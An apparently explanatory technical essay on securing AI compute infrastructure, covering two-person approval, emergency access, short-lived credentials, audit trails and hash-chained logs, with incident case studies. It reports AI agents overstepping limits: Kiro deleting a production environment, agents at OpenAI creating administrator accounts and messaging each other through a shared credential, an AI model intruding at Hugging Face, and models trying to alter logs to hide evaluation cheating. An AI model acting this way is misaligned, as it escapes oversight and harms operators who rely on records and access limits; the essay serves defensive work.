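In mid-December 2025, a service that shows Amazon's cloud customers their spending was interrupted for 13 hours. *An AI coding bot took down Amazon Web Services*, a Financial Times article (Rosner-Uddin, 2026), cites four people familiar with the matter, who said that engineers had let Amazon's coding agent Kiro make changes. The agent chose to delete and recreate the environment. Employees told the newspaper that Amazon gave its AI tools the same permissions as their operators, and that the engineers had not required the usual second approval for such changes.

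Amazon replied that the cause was user error, specifically a misconfigured role, and that any other tool or a manual action could have caused the same problem. The company described the event as a brief interruption to one service in one of its 39 regions and said it had received no customer inquiries about it. It also called the claim that a second event had affected its cloud business "entirely false". GeekWire notes that the Financial Times had reported that Amazon acknowledged a second incident. Both accounts may be right if that incident happened outside the cloud services that customers use.

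Both accounts of the incident agree that the engineer's role was too broad, so for access control it matters little whether the engineer or the agent was to blame. Amazon has since made peer review mandatory for production access, which suggests that one person could previously make such a change alone. The Stack notes that the company did not define a "peer" or make clear whether the rule covers an agent's access.

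Amazon also said that Kiro asks for authorisation by default before it acts, but it asks the engineer running it. When an agent uses that engineer's identity, it can make any change the engineer could make alone, without a second person's approval. A separate account for the agent doesn't solve this if the same engineer controls both accounts, so the second approval has to come from someone who is not running the agent. The separate account is still useful because it lets the approval system identify the agent's changes and apply stricter rules to them.

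A dispute over Amazon's retail website followed in March 2026, when *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) relayed a Financial Times report of four serious incidents in one week. Amazon said that only one recent incident involved an AI tool, and that none involved AI-written code. In that incident, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that the tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. The company denied introducing new approval requirements for engineers who use AI, but conceded that its systems had let the mistake spread further than it should have. A staged rollout might have helped, but restricting the AI tool's permissions would not have, because a person made the change.

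### What a second approval is worth

Suppose an intruder has a 2% chance of taking over any given account during a year. If one person can make a change alone, the intruder has a 2% chance of being able to make it. If two particular people must both approve the change, and their risks are independent, the chance is 0.02 × 0.02 = 0.0004, or 0.04%.

Suppose that one identity administrator can reset both people's logins, or create two new accounts with the right to approve. An intruder who takes over that administrator's account doesn't need either original account. The chance that an intruder can get a change approved becomes 1 − (1 − 0.02)(1 − 0.0004), or about 2.04%, so the second approval adds almost no protection. The agents that created their own administrator accounts at OpenAI in July 2026 showed that intruders do use this power.

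Most approval rules also accept any two members of a team, which gives an intruder more pairs to choose from. Czapiński and Wolafka consider 14 people a healthy size for an on-call team. The table uses that number and the same 2% risk.

| Who can complete the change | Chance that an intruder can |
|---|---|
| One named person | 2% |
| Two named people together | 0.04% |
| Any one of 14 people | 25% |
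| Any two of 14 people together | 3.1% |
| Two named people together, or one identity administrator | 2.04% |
| Two named people together, or any of three identity administrators | 5.9% |

In the team of 14, requiring a second person cuts the risk by a factor of eight, compared with a factor of 50 for the named pair. The rule helps even less when one attack can compromise both accounts. Suppose an intruder who has the first account has a 10% chance of also having the second, perhaps because both people received the same phishing message. The named pair's risk is then 0.2% instead of 0.04%.

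An identity administrator could get around two-person approval by resetting an approver's account or adding an account to the list of approvers. Operators can prevent this by requiring two people for account resets and for changes to the list. They can also make a new or recently reset account wait a day before it can approve anything. Hardware keys for approvers also help, provided no administrator can register a new key alone.

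### Approving a command or approving access

Google has tried to remove people's direct access to its live services. Czapiński and Wolafka present a rule that every change must be made by automation, checked by software beforehand, or made through audited emergency access. They argue that this protects against accidents as well as attacks. If each engineer has a 0.1% chance of causing a major outage by mistake, the chance of at least one outage is under 1.4% for a team of 14, but over 75% for the 1,400 engineers who run 100 services.

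An engineer who needs to run a command manually sends it to a proxy, a program that relays commands to the service. The proxy requests permission from an approval service, which notifies the people who may approve. Once one of them reviews and approves the request, the proxy runs the command. The proxy also records who did what, when and why, and limits how quickly commands can run. The engineer's own account does not need access to change the service directly, so a stolen login is not enough to change it.

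Google's engineers examined a sample of the company's outage reviews and estimated that this approach could have prevented or reduced about 13% of the outages in scope. They judged that the savings were much larger than the cost. The 2019 estimate relies on hindsight, and the company decided which outages were in scope. It covers automation, safety checks and speed limits together, so it does not show how much a second approval helps on its own. Google kept the general approach. *How Google SREs Modify Production Resources Securely & Safely* (Beekley, 2022) describes a framework that automates most operations and leaves manual routes for the rest.

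Anthropic uses two-party approval to protect model weights (a model's parameters). Under the procedure it published in 2025, an employee who needs access authenticates with a physical security key, gives a reason and gets a second person's authorisation at the time of the request. The access expires automatically. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in February, applies the rule to weights and "other sensitive resources". The October 2026 version of its *Frontier Safety Roadmap* commits the company to keeping its protections at least as rigorous as they were in February.

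The second approver at Google sees a particular command, while the one at Anthropic agrees to a period of access. Anthropic's published description mentions no further approvals for what the employee does in that time. The company excludes "sophisticated insiders" from the threats its weight protections are meant to stop, and defines them to include anyone who can request temporary access to systems that process the weights. Its two-party rule therefore mainly protects against someone who steals one employee's account, and less against the employee.

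### Careless approvers, willing accomplices and delay

Critics of two-person approval say people approve things without reading them, and there is good evidence that they do. When Anthropic's coding agent wants to run an unfamiliar command, the system usually shows the command to the employee first. The company found that this review seemed weak against even simple attempts to make a command look relevant, probably because nearly all commands are harmless and people stop being careful. Most employees also approve code changes and simple commands automatically.

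Those employees were checking their own agents, and might read a colleague's change more closely. But Anthropic reports a similar problem with its training environments, where human reviewers dismissed some correct warnings as false alarms and left flawed environments in use. The amount of code to review is also growing. Tom's Hardware reports that by about May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged, and a typical engineer was merging eight times as much per quarter as in 2021–2025.

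If an approver carelessly lets one in three harmful changes through, an intruder often needs only the proposer's account, and the chance of success rises from 0.04% to about 0.7%. That is still roughly a third of the 2% risk without review, so even a careless approver is worth having.

The best remedy is probably to ask people for fewer approvals. Software can accept routine changes that meet fixed rules, leaving reviewers more time for changes to boot images, accounts and filters. AI can also help, and Anthropic now runs an automated review of infrastructure code before merging it. In an early test, an AI supervisor for the company's coding agents caught 91% of 187 simulated attacks, but in everyday use it flagged around 10,000 cases a week. Other models filter and summarise these cases, and a researcher reads the summaries and about 20 full transcripts.

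An AI reviewer does not get bored, but if it is built on the same model as the AI that wrote the change, it may miss the same mistakes. An intruder who can mislead one of them may also be able to mislead the other. Dangerous changes should still need a second person's approval, even when an AI has reviewed them.

Clark and Wilson's approach makes fraud harder because a dishonest employee has to find a partner, and anyone they ask might report them, but two people can still agree to cheat. A more common problem may be colleagues who approve each other's work as a favour, or who don't feel able to refuse a manager.

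Letting the system choose the approver helps with both. In a team of 14 with one willing accomplice, a dishonest engineer who can pick the approver will always get approval. If the system picks at random from the other 13, the chance of it picking the accomplice is 1 in 13, or about 8%. The system must then prevent the engineer from withdrawing and resubmitting the request until the accomplice is picked.

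The strongest objection to requiring approval during an outage is the delay. If all 8,000 GPUs on the invented cluster are idle, waiting 15 minutes for approval wastes 2,000 GPU-hours. This is a strong argument against requiring approval for every repair. Reviewers can instead approve an automated repair program once, along with a limit on how many machines it may remove per hour without further approval. The delay then affects only unusual faults and repairs that exceed the limit.

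### Emergency access

Emergency access, which engineers often call "break-glass", is a prearranged way to bypass the normal approvals during an outage. Using it triggers alarms and a later review. It lets operators keep strict rules the rest of the time without risking a long shutdown when nobody is awake to approve a repair.

Czapiński and Wolafka describe fallbacks that depend on what has failed. If the approval service is down, an engineer can ask the people who run it for help, or give a reason and request to act alone, which should alert security staff. If something the proxy depends on has failed, the proxy's operators can switch it to an emergency mode that, for example, stores its records locally. If the proxy itself is down, the engineer can request temporary membership of the groups with direct access to the service.

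Each of these routes can let one person act alone again, so an intruder may prefer them to the normal one. If any of 14 on-call engineers can use emergency access alone, the chance that an intruder can use it during the year is back to 25%, and the two-person rule on ordinary changes does not reduce it. An intruder who can cause an outage may also be able to create the excuse for using emergency access.

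Alarms only partly protect the cluster because they go off after the intruder has access, and intruders as fast as those at Hugging Face could do great damage before anyone responds. Emergency roles should therefore cover only what an outage requires, such as stopping jobs, isolating nodes and restoring an image that reviewers have already approved. Few outages require someone to create administrator accounts, read every secret or turn off logging.

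Some outages require emergency access, especially when the identity provider has failed and nobody can log in. The emergency credential must work without that provider, so it is often a long-lived password or key, which a thief can use for longer than a temporary credential. Operators can keep it offline and divide it between two people, though this slows the response. They should also replace it after each use, because anyone who has used it could have kept a copy.

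Emergency access can also become a habit. Engineers may start using it for ordinary work because it is quicker than asking a colleague, and security staff who see an alarm every day will soon ignore it. Czapiński and Wolafka suggest counting how often people use emergency procedures when there is no emergency. A count near zero is a good sign only if the team also practises the procedure, since an emergency credential that nobody has tried for two years may not work when they need it.

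## Short-lived credentials and temporary administrator rights

A thief can use a stolen password for as long as it works, which may be years. Operators can reduce this risk in two ways that people often confuse. They can issue short-lived credentials, which stop working after a set time, perhaps an hour. They can also grant temporary rights, which administrators hold only while they need them, whatever credential they log in with.

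Suppose an engineer gets a new certificate every morning but is a permanent member of the cluster-admin group. Someone who copies today's certificate loses access tonight, but someone who controls the engineer's laptop can act as cluster-admin on any day. Suppose instead that the engineer has a permanent password and an ordinary account, which gains administrator rights for two hours on request. Someone who steals the password has little power for most of the week, but can keep looking for a chance to use those rights for as long as the password works.

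### Credentials that expire

Administrators usually log in to Linux servers with SSH, a protocol for encrypted remote connections. Each administrator has a private key, and each server keeps a list of the public keys it accepts. A key works on a server until someone deletes it from that server's list, so one forgotten entry on a cluster of 1,000 nodes can let a former employee back in.

An internal certificate authority replaces the lists of engineers' public keys on each server. The engineer logs in to the identity provider, and their laptop creates a new pair of keys and sends the public one to the authority. The authority signs a certificate containing that key, the account names the engineer may use, and a start and end time, often eight to 12 hours apart. Each server stores only the authority's public key. At login, the server checks the signature, the times and the account name, and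 makes the laptop prove that it has the matching private key.

The server checks the certificate's end time only at login, so a session that starts at 4:59 p.m. can continue after it expires at 5:00. Sites that want access to end on time must also close open sessions.

The authority can also sign certificates for servers, so that engineers know they have reached the right machine. This works only if each server has its own key. CERT.hr's *CVE-2026-24218* describes a flaw in DGX OS, the operating system of NVIDIA's GPU servers. The factory cloned one system image onto many machines, which gave them the same SSH keys, so an attacker who had the key could impersonate any of those machines.

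Kubernetes ties service account tokens to individual pods. When a pod starts, the kubelet, the Kubernetes program on its node, requests a token from the API server. The API server signs a token that lists the service account, the pod, the services that should accept it, and its expiry time. The kubelet saves the token in a file inside the pod and replaces it after 80% of its lifetime, or every 48 minutes for a one-hour token. Once someone deletes the pod, the API server rejects its token, even if it has not expired. Other services may check only the signature and expiry time, and would still accept it.

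These tokens can last much longer than they appear to. Some older programs read the token file only once, so Kubernetes has long extended automatically mounted tokens to as much as a year by default, even though it replaces the file about every hour. Operators can turn the extension off. A request can also specify a longer life, and the storage driver's tokens that the intruders obtained at Hugging Face lasted 24 hours.

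SPIFFE, an open standard for identifying programs, removes the need to store a first password or key for each program. In its main implementation, SPIRE, an agent on each node first proves the node's identity to a central server, for example with a security chip on the main board. A program can then request an identity from the agent on its node without presenting a credential. The agent uses the operating system to identify the process making the request, and Kubernetes to identify the process's pod. If these match an entry in a list of registered programs, the agent gives the program a certificate, typically valid for an hour, and renews it about halfway through that period.

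If an attacker copies a program's short-lived credentials, they soon expire. An attacker with root on the node can still deceive the agent about which process is asking, and so collect the identity of every program registered on that node. The central server should therefore give each agent only the identities that belong on its node.

### Rights that expire

Just-in-time elevation means granting administrative rights on request for a limited time. Suppose a storage driver fails, and the engineer on duty can normally only read logs. The engineer requests permission to edit the driver in one namespace for two hours and links to the fault report as the reason. After a colleague approves, the elevation service adds the engineer to a group with that permission. After two hours, it removes the engineer from the group. It must also cancel any tokens that carry the extra permission, because they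 would otherwise work until they expired.

Anything created during those two hours remains after the rights expire. A thief with temporary cluster-admin rights could create a permanent administrator account and keep access that way. Revoking a credential can leave a similar gap. GitHub warns that when an organisation revokes one type of access token, SSH keys created with the token continue to work. Temporary roles should therefore exclude permission to create accounts, keys and roles whenever the task allows.

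Forty administrators with permanent rights hold them for a total of 40 × 168 = 6,720 account-hours a week. If each has elevated rights for only two hours a week, the total drops to 80 account-hours, a factor of 84. The risk falls by less than that. Someone who gets into one of these accounts at a random moment has a 1.2% chance of finding it elevated, but an intruder who stays on an administrator's laptop all week can wait until the account is elevated.

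Administrators also tend to elevate their accounts at the same times of day. If all elevations fall at random within a 40-hour working week, each account is elevated for 5% of working hours. The chance that at least one of the 40 accounts is elevated at a given moment in those hours is 1 − 0.95^40, or 87%. An intruder who has compromised the whole team, perhaps through a tool they all use, would rarely have to wait long for an elevated account.

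The elevation service can make anyone an administrator at any time, so it needs as much protection as the identity provider.

### How long a stolen token works

If a token lasts for time L and a thief copies it at a random moment, the time left is equally likely to be anything from zero to L, so the average is L/2. Replacing tokens before they expire raises this average slightly, because the thief never finds a token near the end of its life. Kubernetes replaces a one-hour token after 48 minutes, so a thief who copies it from the token file has an average of 36 minutes left instead of 30.

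A few long-lived tokens can matter more than all the others. Suppose a service issues nine one-hour tokens for every 24-hour one. The 24-hour tokens make up 73% of the valid tokens at any moment because they last longer. A thief who copies a valid token at random therefore has 8.9 hours left on average, compared with the 1.7 hours suggested by halving the average lifetime of 3.3 hours. The general formula for the average time left is E[L²] / (2E[L]), where L is a token's lifetime and E means the average over all the tokens issued. Operators should therefore shorten the longest lifetimes first.

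The value of expiry also depends on how soon the thief acts. LiteLLM is an open-source program that connects software to AI models. After an attack on its users in October 2026, the attacker was testing stolen Amazon cloud keys within about four and a half hours, according to The Vanguard USA's *How one unrevoked key let attackers poison LiteLLM* (2026). In August, a researcher reported that credentials from an attack in March still worked 141 days after malicious versions of LiteLLM appeared. The table gives the chance that a credential copied at a random moment would still be valid after each delay, if nobody revoked it.

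| Lifetime | Average time left | Valid after 4.5 hours | Valid after 141 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 30 minutes | 0% | 0% |
| 8 hours | 4 hours | 44% | 0% |
| 24 hours | 12 hours | 81% | 0% |
| 90 days | 45 days | 99.8% | 0% |
| 1 year | 6 months | Over 99.9% | 61% |
| No expiry | Unlimited | 100% | 100% |

Even a 90-day limit would have made the March credentials useless by August, but only lifetimes of a few hours offer much protection against a thief who acts the same day. Thieves are also getting faster. TechRadar's *An AI-assisted hacking campaign stole over 50,000 logins from 19,000 servers* describes a ten-day campaign in November 2026 in which AI agents stole credentials, tested which ones worked and ranked them by value.

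### Stolen in March, still working in August

The attack in March began with Trivy, a security scanner made by Aqua Security. In late February, someone stole an access token belonging to Trivy's automation account. Aqua started replacing its credentials on 1 March, but later wrote, in an analysis quoted by Trend Micro, that the replacement "wasn't atomic and attackers may have been privy to refreshed tokens". Some old credentials still worked while Aqua issued new ones, so the intruders may have used the old ones to read the new. On 19 March, the criminal group TeamPCP used credentials that still worked to put malware into 76 of the 77 release tags of a Trivy component.

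LiteLLM's build system ran the compromised scanner, and the group obtained a token for publishing on PyPI, the main public library of Python software. On 24 March it published two malicious versions of LiteLLM. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) gives an exposure of about 40 minutes, but PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) gives two hours and 32 minutes from upload to quarantine, with more than 119,000 downloads. PyPI's figure is probably better, because PyPI carried out the quarantine and its report breaks down the delay. The malware searched for SSH keys, cloud credentials, Kubernetes tokens and database passwords, and LiteLLM told affected users to replace every credential on their systems.

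In August, two security companies reported on an archive of stolen data that they linked to about 2,500 organisations. One of these organisations told security researcher Kevin Beaumont that it had already replaced everything. Beaumont checked that its disclosure policy allowed testing, tried the credentials, and found that some still worked, according to TechRadar's *Massive supply-chain attack sees terabytes of data* (2026).

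This is thin evidence of a wider problem. Cardiet (2026), in *The Credentials Were Rotated. They Still Worked*, notes that it comes from one post about one unnamed organisation. It is also unclear whether these credentials came from LiteLLM's packages. For 2,085 of the 2,188 organisations in the archive, the records show that the malware was collecting data before 24 March, which points to Trivy instead. CloudSEK, one of the two companies, warns that an organisation's presence in the archive does not prove that anyone stole its credentials.

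Cardiet's employer, the security company Vectra AI, ran the compromised scanner on 19 and 20 March, but reports that the exposed credentials were short-lived ones issued for single jobs. They would have expired by August even if nobody had noticed the theft.

Rotation means replacing a credential, while revocation means making the old one stop working. A team can install a new key in every program and forget to revoke the old key, which still works for anyone who has a copy. The only reliable check is to try the old key and see whether the service refuses it. In 2025, an xAI employee published a key that gave access to at least 60 private models. KrebsOnSecurity's *xAI Dev Leaks API Key for Private SpaceX, Tesla LLMs* (2025) reports that the key still worked on 30 April, although a company that scans for leaked keys had alerted the employee on 2 March.

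To avoid Aqua's problem, operators have to cut off every identity the intruder might hold before they issue replacements, which also interrupts legitimate work. GitHub's *Credential revocation and deauthorization by token type* (2026) describes a way to limit the interruption by revoking only one type of credential, such as SSH keys. This is useful if the operators know what the intruder took. If they don't, a credential they leave working may let the intruder read the replacements.

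### Sixteen days at Brev

*NVIDIA Brev security breach may have exposed SSH keys*, from Tom's Hardware, quotes a notice that NVIDIA sent to customers of Brev, its cloud platform for developers. Intruders were active on the platform from 4 to 20 October 2026 and may have obtained the SSH keys that Brev sets up for customers' virtual machines. NVIDIA replaced the keys, updated the machines and found no evidence of misuse. It has not disclosed how the intruders got in or whether they reached customers' data. Misuse could still have gone undetected, because a login with a stolen key looks much like a login by its owner.

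An intruder who copied a permanent key on 4 October could have used it for at least 16 days. With eight-hour certificates, any copied certificate would have stopped working within eight hours of the intruders' departure, even on a machine NVIDIA forgot to update. Certificates would have made less difference during the 16 days if the intruders could have kept collecting new ones from the platform.

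Brev was one of at least nine AI development platforms that had security incidents that month, according to the security company Wiz. In two related cases, thieves used stolen credentials for Bedrock, Amazon's AI service, to run up about $100,000 of usage at list prices. In one of those cases, they made roughly 1.7 million requests in 13 hours. At that rate, a credential that expired after an hour would still have allowed about 130,000 requests.

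### An intruder who is still inside

Expiry works best after operators have removed an intruder, because it makes any copied credentials useless. It does little to remove an intruder who is still on the machine, since someone who controls a pod that gets a new token every 48 minutes can read each token as it arrives. Keeping credentials out of files does not prevent this. eSecurity Planet's *Wiz Finds Active LiteLLM and MCP Attacks Targeting AI Infrastructure* reports that attackers looked in the running program for LiteLLM's master key, which controls the whole gateway.

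LiteLLM's second compromise, in October, is a good test of short-lived credentials because the project had adopted them after the first. It had switched to PyPI's Trusted Publishers system, so there was no longer a permanent publishing token to steal. Under that system, the build system proves which project it is working for and gets a token that expires within minutes. IT-Administrator's *LiteLLM* lists further precautions, including signed images and a rule that only an account tied to one office laptop could publish.

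LiteLLM admits that its own pipeline "built, signed and published" a malicious version on 21 October. According to the project's analysis, quoted by The Vanguard USA, someone had committed a file containing the master key of an experimental LiteLLM service to a public repository on 27 May. The team noticed and marked the exposed keys for revocation, but nobody revoked the master key. On 10 October, 136 days after the leak, an attacker used it to take a GitHub token from the service. The token belonged to an owner of LiteLLM's GitHub organisation and gave access to all the organisation's repositories.

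The attacker then stole similar tokens from two engineers. Earlier that week, LiteLLM had relaxed the laptop rule so that any two engineers could start and approve a release. The attacker started the malicious release with one stolen token and approved it with another. PyPI hosted it for less than two hours, according to Help Net Security's *LiteLLM hit by second supply chain attack this year* (2026), and Wiz put the number of downloads at about 49,000.

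Trusted Publishers had closed the route that TeamPCP used in March. But the attacker in October controlled the workflow that could request a publishing token, so they didn't need to steal one. The protection depended on the security of the GitHub accounts behind the workflow, and at least one of those accounts depended on a key that nobody had revoked for more than four months.

### Signing keys and Storm-0558

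Many short-lived tokens are self-contained, meaning that other services can check them without contacting the issuer. The issuer puts the holder's name and an expiry time in the token and signs it with a private key, and other services check the signature with the matching public key. Anyone who steals the private key can therefore create a token for any user with any expiry time, as intruders did at both Hugging Face and OpenAI in July 2026.

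In 2023, a group that Microsoft calls Storm-0558 and links to China used a stolen signing key to forge login tokens and read email. Microsoft had created the key in 2016 to sign tokens for consumer accounts, but a separate flaw made its business email service accept them too. The US Cyber Safety Review Board, a government panel, reported in 2024 that the group got into the mailboxes of more than 500 people at 22 organisations. The group took about 60,000 messages from the State Department alone. The intrusion began in May, and Microsoft blocked the forged tokens in late June.

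The board found that Microsoft used to replace its consumer signing keys by hand, but stopped in 2021 after the process contributed to a major outage. Microsoft also had no automatic alert for keys that were too old. Nobody has established how the group got the key. Microsoft first suggested that the key had leaked in a crash dump, but said in 2024 that it had found no crash dump containing it.

A hardware security module makes this kind of theft much harder. It stores a private key and signs data on request, but is designed never to release the key. An intruder who takes over the issuing service can still get the module to sign tokens, including tokens that become valid next month. Operators should therefore replace the key after removing the intruder, even though the key never left the module.

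By default, Kubernetes keeps its key for signing service account tokens in a file on the control plane's machines, though recent versions can leave the signing to an external service that uses such a module. Slurm's MUNGE key is harder to protect because every node needs a copy. MUNGE's messages expire after five minutes by default, but a thief with the key can make new ones.

To replace a signing key in an orderly way, the issuer first publishes the new public key alongside the old one. Once every service has the new key, the issuer starts signing with the matching private key. It removes the old public key after the last old token has expired. With one-hour tokens, this can take a morning. If some tokens last a year, the operators must either accept the old key for another year or break the programs that still use those tokens.

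After a signing key is stolen, operators have to remove the old public key from every service immediately. This also invalidates the genuine tokens, so every program has to get a new one. The disruption is far smaller where tokens are short-lived, because programs already replace them many times a day. Frequent renewal therefore makes operators less afraid to replace a stolen key.

### Outages and week-long jobs

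Short-lived credentials make everyone depend on the service that issues them. During an authentication failure at GitHub, the software security company Cycode received revocation errors for valid tokens. Some of its customers' connections stopped working, although nobody had withdrawn their access.

If the programs on a cluster have one-hour certificates and renew them halfway through, each certificate has between 30 and 60 minutes left at any moment. If the issuing service fails for less than 30 minutes, no program loses access. After 45 minutes half have lost it, and after an hour they all have. With 24-hour certificates, every program would keep access through an outage of up to 12 hours, but a copied certificate would remain valid for another 18 hours on average instead of 45 minutes.

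Engineers are more likely than programs to be locked out when the service that issues certificates fails, because they often request a certificate only when they need one. If the service runs on the cluster that has failed, the people who could fix the cluster may be unable to log in. Operators can reduce this risk by running copies of the service elsewhere and giving on-call engineers a certificate at the start of each shift. They also need emergency access in case every copy fails. The risk of lockout is a good reason to give people certificates that last several hours, even if programs can use shorter-lived ones.

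Long training jobs have to renew their credentials while they run, and expired credentials have crashed a Reflection AI training run. With one-hour tokens replaced every 48 minutes, each pod needs 210 renewals a week, so a job with 1,000 pods needs 210,000. If one renewal in a million failed without a retry, the job would have a 19% chance of at least one failure in a week, and one failed process can stop the whole job. Retrying during the 12 minutes left on each token makes failure very unlikely, unless the issuing service is down. The training program also has to reread the token file, because a program that reads it only at the start will lose access within an hour.

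A credential can acceptably last longer if its permissions are narrow. For example, a job might have a week-long token that can only add new files to its own checkpoint folder, and get a separate short-lived token to load the latest checkpoint whenever it starts. A thief with the week-long token could fill the folder with junk but could not read the model or delete earlier checkpoints, so stealing it would do much less damage than an hour of cluster-admin access.

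## Audit trails: records an administrator cannot quietly change

Short-lived credentials limit how long a thief can act, but operators still have to find out what the thief did. They need an audit trail that records who did what, when and under which authority, and that the person who acted cannot alter unnoticed.

A useful entry records who acted, whose authority they used, what they acted on and what happened. For example, an entry might show that an engineer successfully replaced the boot image at 14:05, using editing rights that a colleague had approved until 16:00. The trail should also include refused requests, because a burst of them may be the first sign that someone is testing a stolen credential.

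Monitoring, unlike an audit trail, measures the condition of the machines. It can show that a GPU was busy at 3 a.m., but not who started the job. A flaw in NVIDIA's DCGM Exporter could have cut operators off from readings of their GPUs' health and activity, according to Help Net Security's *High-severity NVIDIA vulnerability lets unauthenticated attackers crash GPU monitoring* (2026). Most sites can manage without an hour of temperature readings, but an hour missing from an audit trail is more serious because it could hide what an administrator did in that time.

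Ordinary debugging logs are a poor substitute for an audit trail. Developers write them to find faults, so they often leave out who made a request, and many programs discard old entries when the disk fills up.

### What to record at each layer

In Kubernetes, the API server is the best place to start an audit trail. A self-managed API server keeps no audit log by default. An administrator has to supply an audit policy, which is a list of rules that assign each kind of request one of four logging levels.

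| Level | What the API server records | Sensible use |
|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing | Routine health checks |
| Metadata | Identity, time, action, object and result, without any contents | Secrets and token requests |
| Request | The same, plus what the caller sent | Changes to roles, bindings and pods |
| RequestResponse | The same, plus what the server sent back | A few harmless objects whose exact state matters |

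The server applies the first rule that matches, so a carelessly written rule near the top of the list can exclude requests that a later rule would have recorded.

If an administrator impersonates another identity, the log entry records both. Remote shells are harder to follow because the API server records who opened a shell in which pod, but not what they typed. Commands sent through the node proxy bypass the API server's log altogether. A site that allows remote shells or node proxy access needs another recorder, such as a separate proxy that relays and logs each command.

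Elastic, which sells security-monitoring software, has listed the Kubernetes events that would have exposed the intruders at Hugging Face. They include rapid reads of many secrets, requests for service account tokens, new privileged pods, and programs checking their own permissions. Elastic also recommends an alert when a cloud credential is first used to look up the identity it belongs to, because a thief often needs that information and a program that has used the same credential for months seldom does.

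The other layers keep their own records, each with gaps.

| Layer | What to record | Common gap |
|---|---|---|
| BMC | Logins, failed logins, new accounts, power commands and firmware updates | The local log is small, and an administrator can clear it |
| Slurm | Changes to accounts, limits and nodes, and who cancelled each job | The scripts that run as root are files, so Slurm does not record edits to them |
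| Secrets manager | Every read, with the secret's name but not its value | A program may keep a copy and use it for months |
| Checkpoint storage | Reads, writes and deletions, with the file's size and hash | Storage may see only the job's service account, not the researcher |
| Prompts and filters | Old and new versions, proposer, approver and time of release | The approved version may differ from the one in use |

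Operators can detect unrecorded changes to Slurm scripts by keeping the scripts in a repository that records each change and regularly comparing the controller's copies with it. For the checkpoint store, logging reads matters as much as logging writes, because copying a model leaves the original unchanged.

### Shared credentials hide who acted

Attribution, or linking an action to the person or program responsible, fails when several of them share a credential. According to OpenAI, its agents began using a package server's shared credential in May 2026 to leave each other messages on the server, without exploiting any flaw. A log that recorded only account names would have shown a conversation among many agents as one account writing files. OpenAI had designed the environment partly to prevent poor attribution of a model's network activity.

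Administrators should log in under their own names and then request extra rights, even when they use a shared account such as root. Each program needs its own service account. If an AI agent works for an engineer, the log entry should name both the agent and the engineer.

Even a record that an administrator cannot change identifies an account, not the person using it. Infosecurity Magazine's *Cryptominer Abuses Linux PAM to Hide From SOC Analysts* describes a campaign that the security company Group-IB found in May 2026. The intruders gained root on Linux servers to mine cryptocurrency, then switched to ordinary users' accounts, which root can do without a password. They spread their activity and scheduled tasks across accounts that nobody was watching. An investigator who relied on the account names would have suspected the wrong people, and the mining software would have returned if only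 the root account had been cleaned up. Linux can label each process with the account that originally logged in, which helps trace such switches, though root can tamper with the labels.

Hugging Face could not tell from its own records who was behind the intrusion into its systems. When it announced the break-in on 16 July, it still did not know which AI model was responsible. Four days later, OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files its agents had left in an account on another company's storage service. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials and had come across both the storage account and the address of OpenAI's package server. The two companies made the connection by comparing records, a week after the last recorded action.

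### Root can rewrite local logs

The miners in Group-IB's report also stopped the servers' logging services and altered the login records. File permissions cannot prevent this because root can change any file on an ordinary Linux machine.

Someone with root access can also falsify measurements, for example by replacing the program that reports how busy each GPU is. Operators can check these readings against a measurement taken outside the server, such as the electricity it draws from the rack. A server that draws full power while its GPUs appear idle needs investigating.

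The most useful remedy is to copy each log entry immediately to a store that the cluster's administrators cannot change. Group-IB recommends forwarding logs in real time. If a node sends its entries once a minute, an intruder who gains root at a random moment can erase an average of 30 seconds of unsent entries, possibly including the record of the break-in. The node's credential for the store should allow it to add entries but not edit or delete them. The store should raise an alarm when a node stops sending, since an intruder who cannot delete old entries can still prevent new ones.

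Kubernetes' audit log is partly protected because the API server writes it on the control plane machines, which root on a GPU node can't directly access. But on a self-managed cluster, someone with cluster-admin may be able to start a privileged pod on a control plane machine and edit the log there. In the cloud, an administrator of the customer's account can often turn the logging off.

The audit-log store should have different administrators from the cluster, and an identity-provider administrator who can join both groups would undo that separation. The store's credentials should not be kept in the cluster's secrets manager, where agents at OpenAI found the credentials for the company's security-monitoring tool.

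There is some evidence that separate records survive attempts to alter them. OpenAI found that models trying to hide their cheating in evaluations sometimes attempted to erase or change their message logs. None of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors used, though a successful attempt would be harder to observe.

### Hash chains and Merkle trees

A separate store still has an administrator, who could change old entries. A cryptographic hash function can make such changes detectable. It turns data of any length into a short value. Changing the data changes the value, and nobody can feasibly find two inputs that produce the same value.

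In a hash chain, the hash for each entry covers the entry and the previous hash:

hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁, xᵢ)

Each log entry is stored with a hash computed from that entry and the previous hash, so changing an old entry changes every hash after it. An administrator who controls the whole store can recalculate the chain, so somebody else must regularly save the latest hash elsewhere. If a saved hash no longer matches the log, someone has changed an entry.

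Hash chains are slow to check. In *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging*, Crosby and Wallach (2009) considered a log with 80 million entries. To prove that a randomly chosen entry is in the chain, the log's keeper may have to supply 800 megabytes of data, which is consistent with an average of 40 million later entries at 20 bytes of hash each. With the tree design that Crosby and Wallach built, the proof takes 3 kilobytes.

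The design starts from a Merkle tree. The keeper hashes each entry, then hashes the results in pairs, then hashes those results in pairs, until one value remains, called the root hash. (It has nothing to do with the root account.)

Suppose a log has eight entries, and an auditor who has saved the root hash wants proof that entry 3 is unchanged. The log's keeper supplies entry 3 and three hashes: one for entry 4, one for entries 1 and 2 together, and one for entries 5 to 8 together. The auditor hashes entry 3, then hashes the result together with each of the three supplied hashes in turn. If the final value equals the saved root hash, the entry is unchanged.

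A proof for a log of n entries needs about log₂ n hashes, so each doubling of the log adds only one. For a million entries, the proof needs 20 hashes, or 640 bytes at 32 bytes each.

A dishonest keeper might also go back to an earlier point in the log, leave out an embarrassing entry and continue from there. Crosby and Wallach therefore have the keeper sign and publish a new root hash after every entry. An auditor can pick any two root hashes, such as those published after the third and seventh entries, and demand proof that they agree. The keeper supplies enough hashes to recalculate both. If the results match the published root hashes, the first three entries are the same in both versions.

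Auditors also have to compare the root hashes they receive, or the keeper could show each of them a different log. At least one auditor must be honest, and somebody must run the checks, because if the keeper knows that nobody will ever check an entry, it can alter that entry without being caught.

The method works at scale. Certificate Transparency, the public record of website certificates, uses it (Nordberg, 2014, *Auditable logs?*). Crosby and Wallach's prototype handled 1,750 entries a second on one processor core, or 10,500 when other hardware did the signing.

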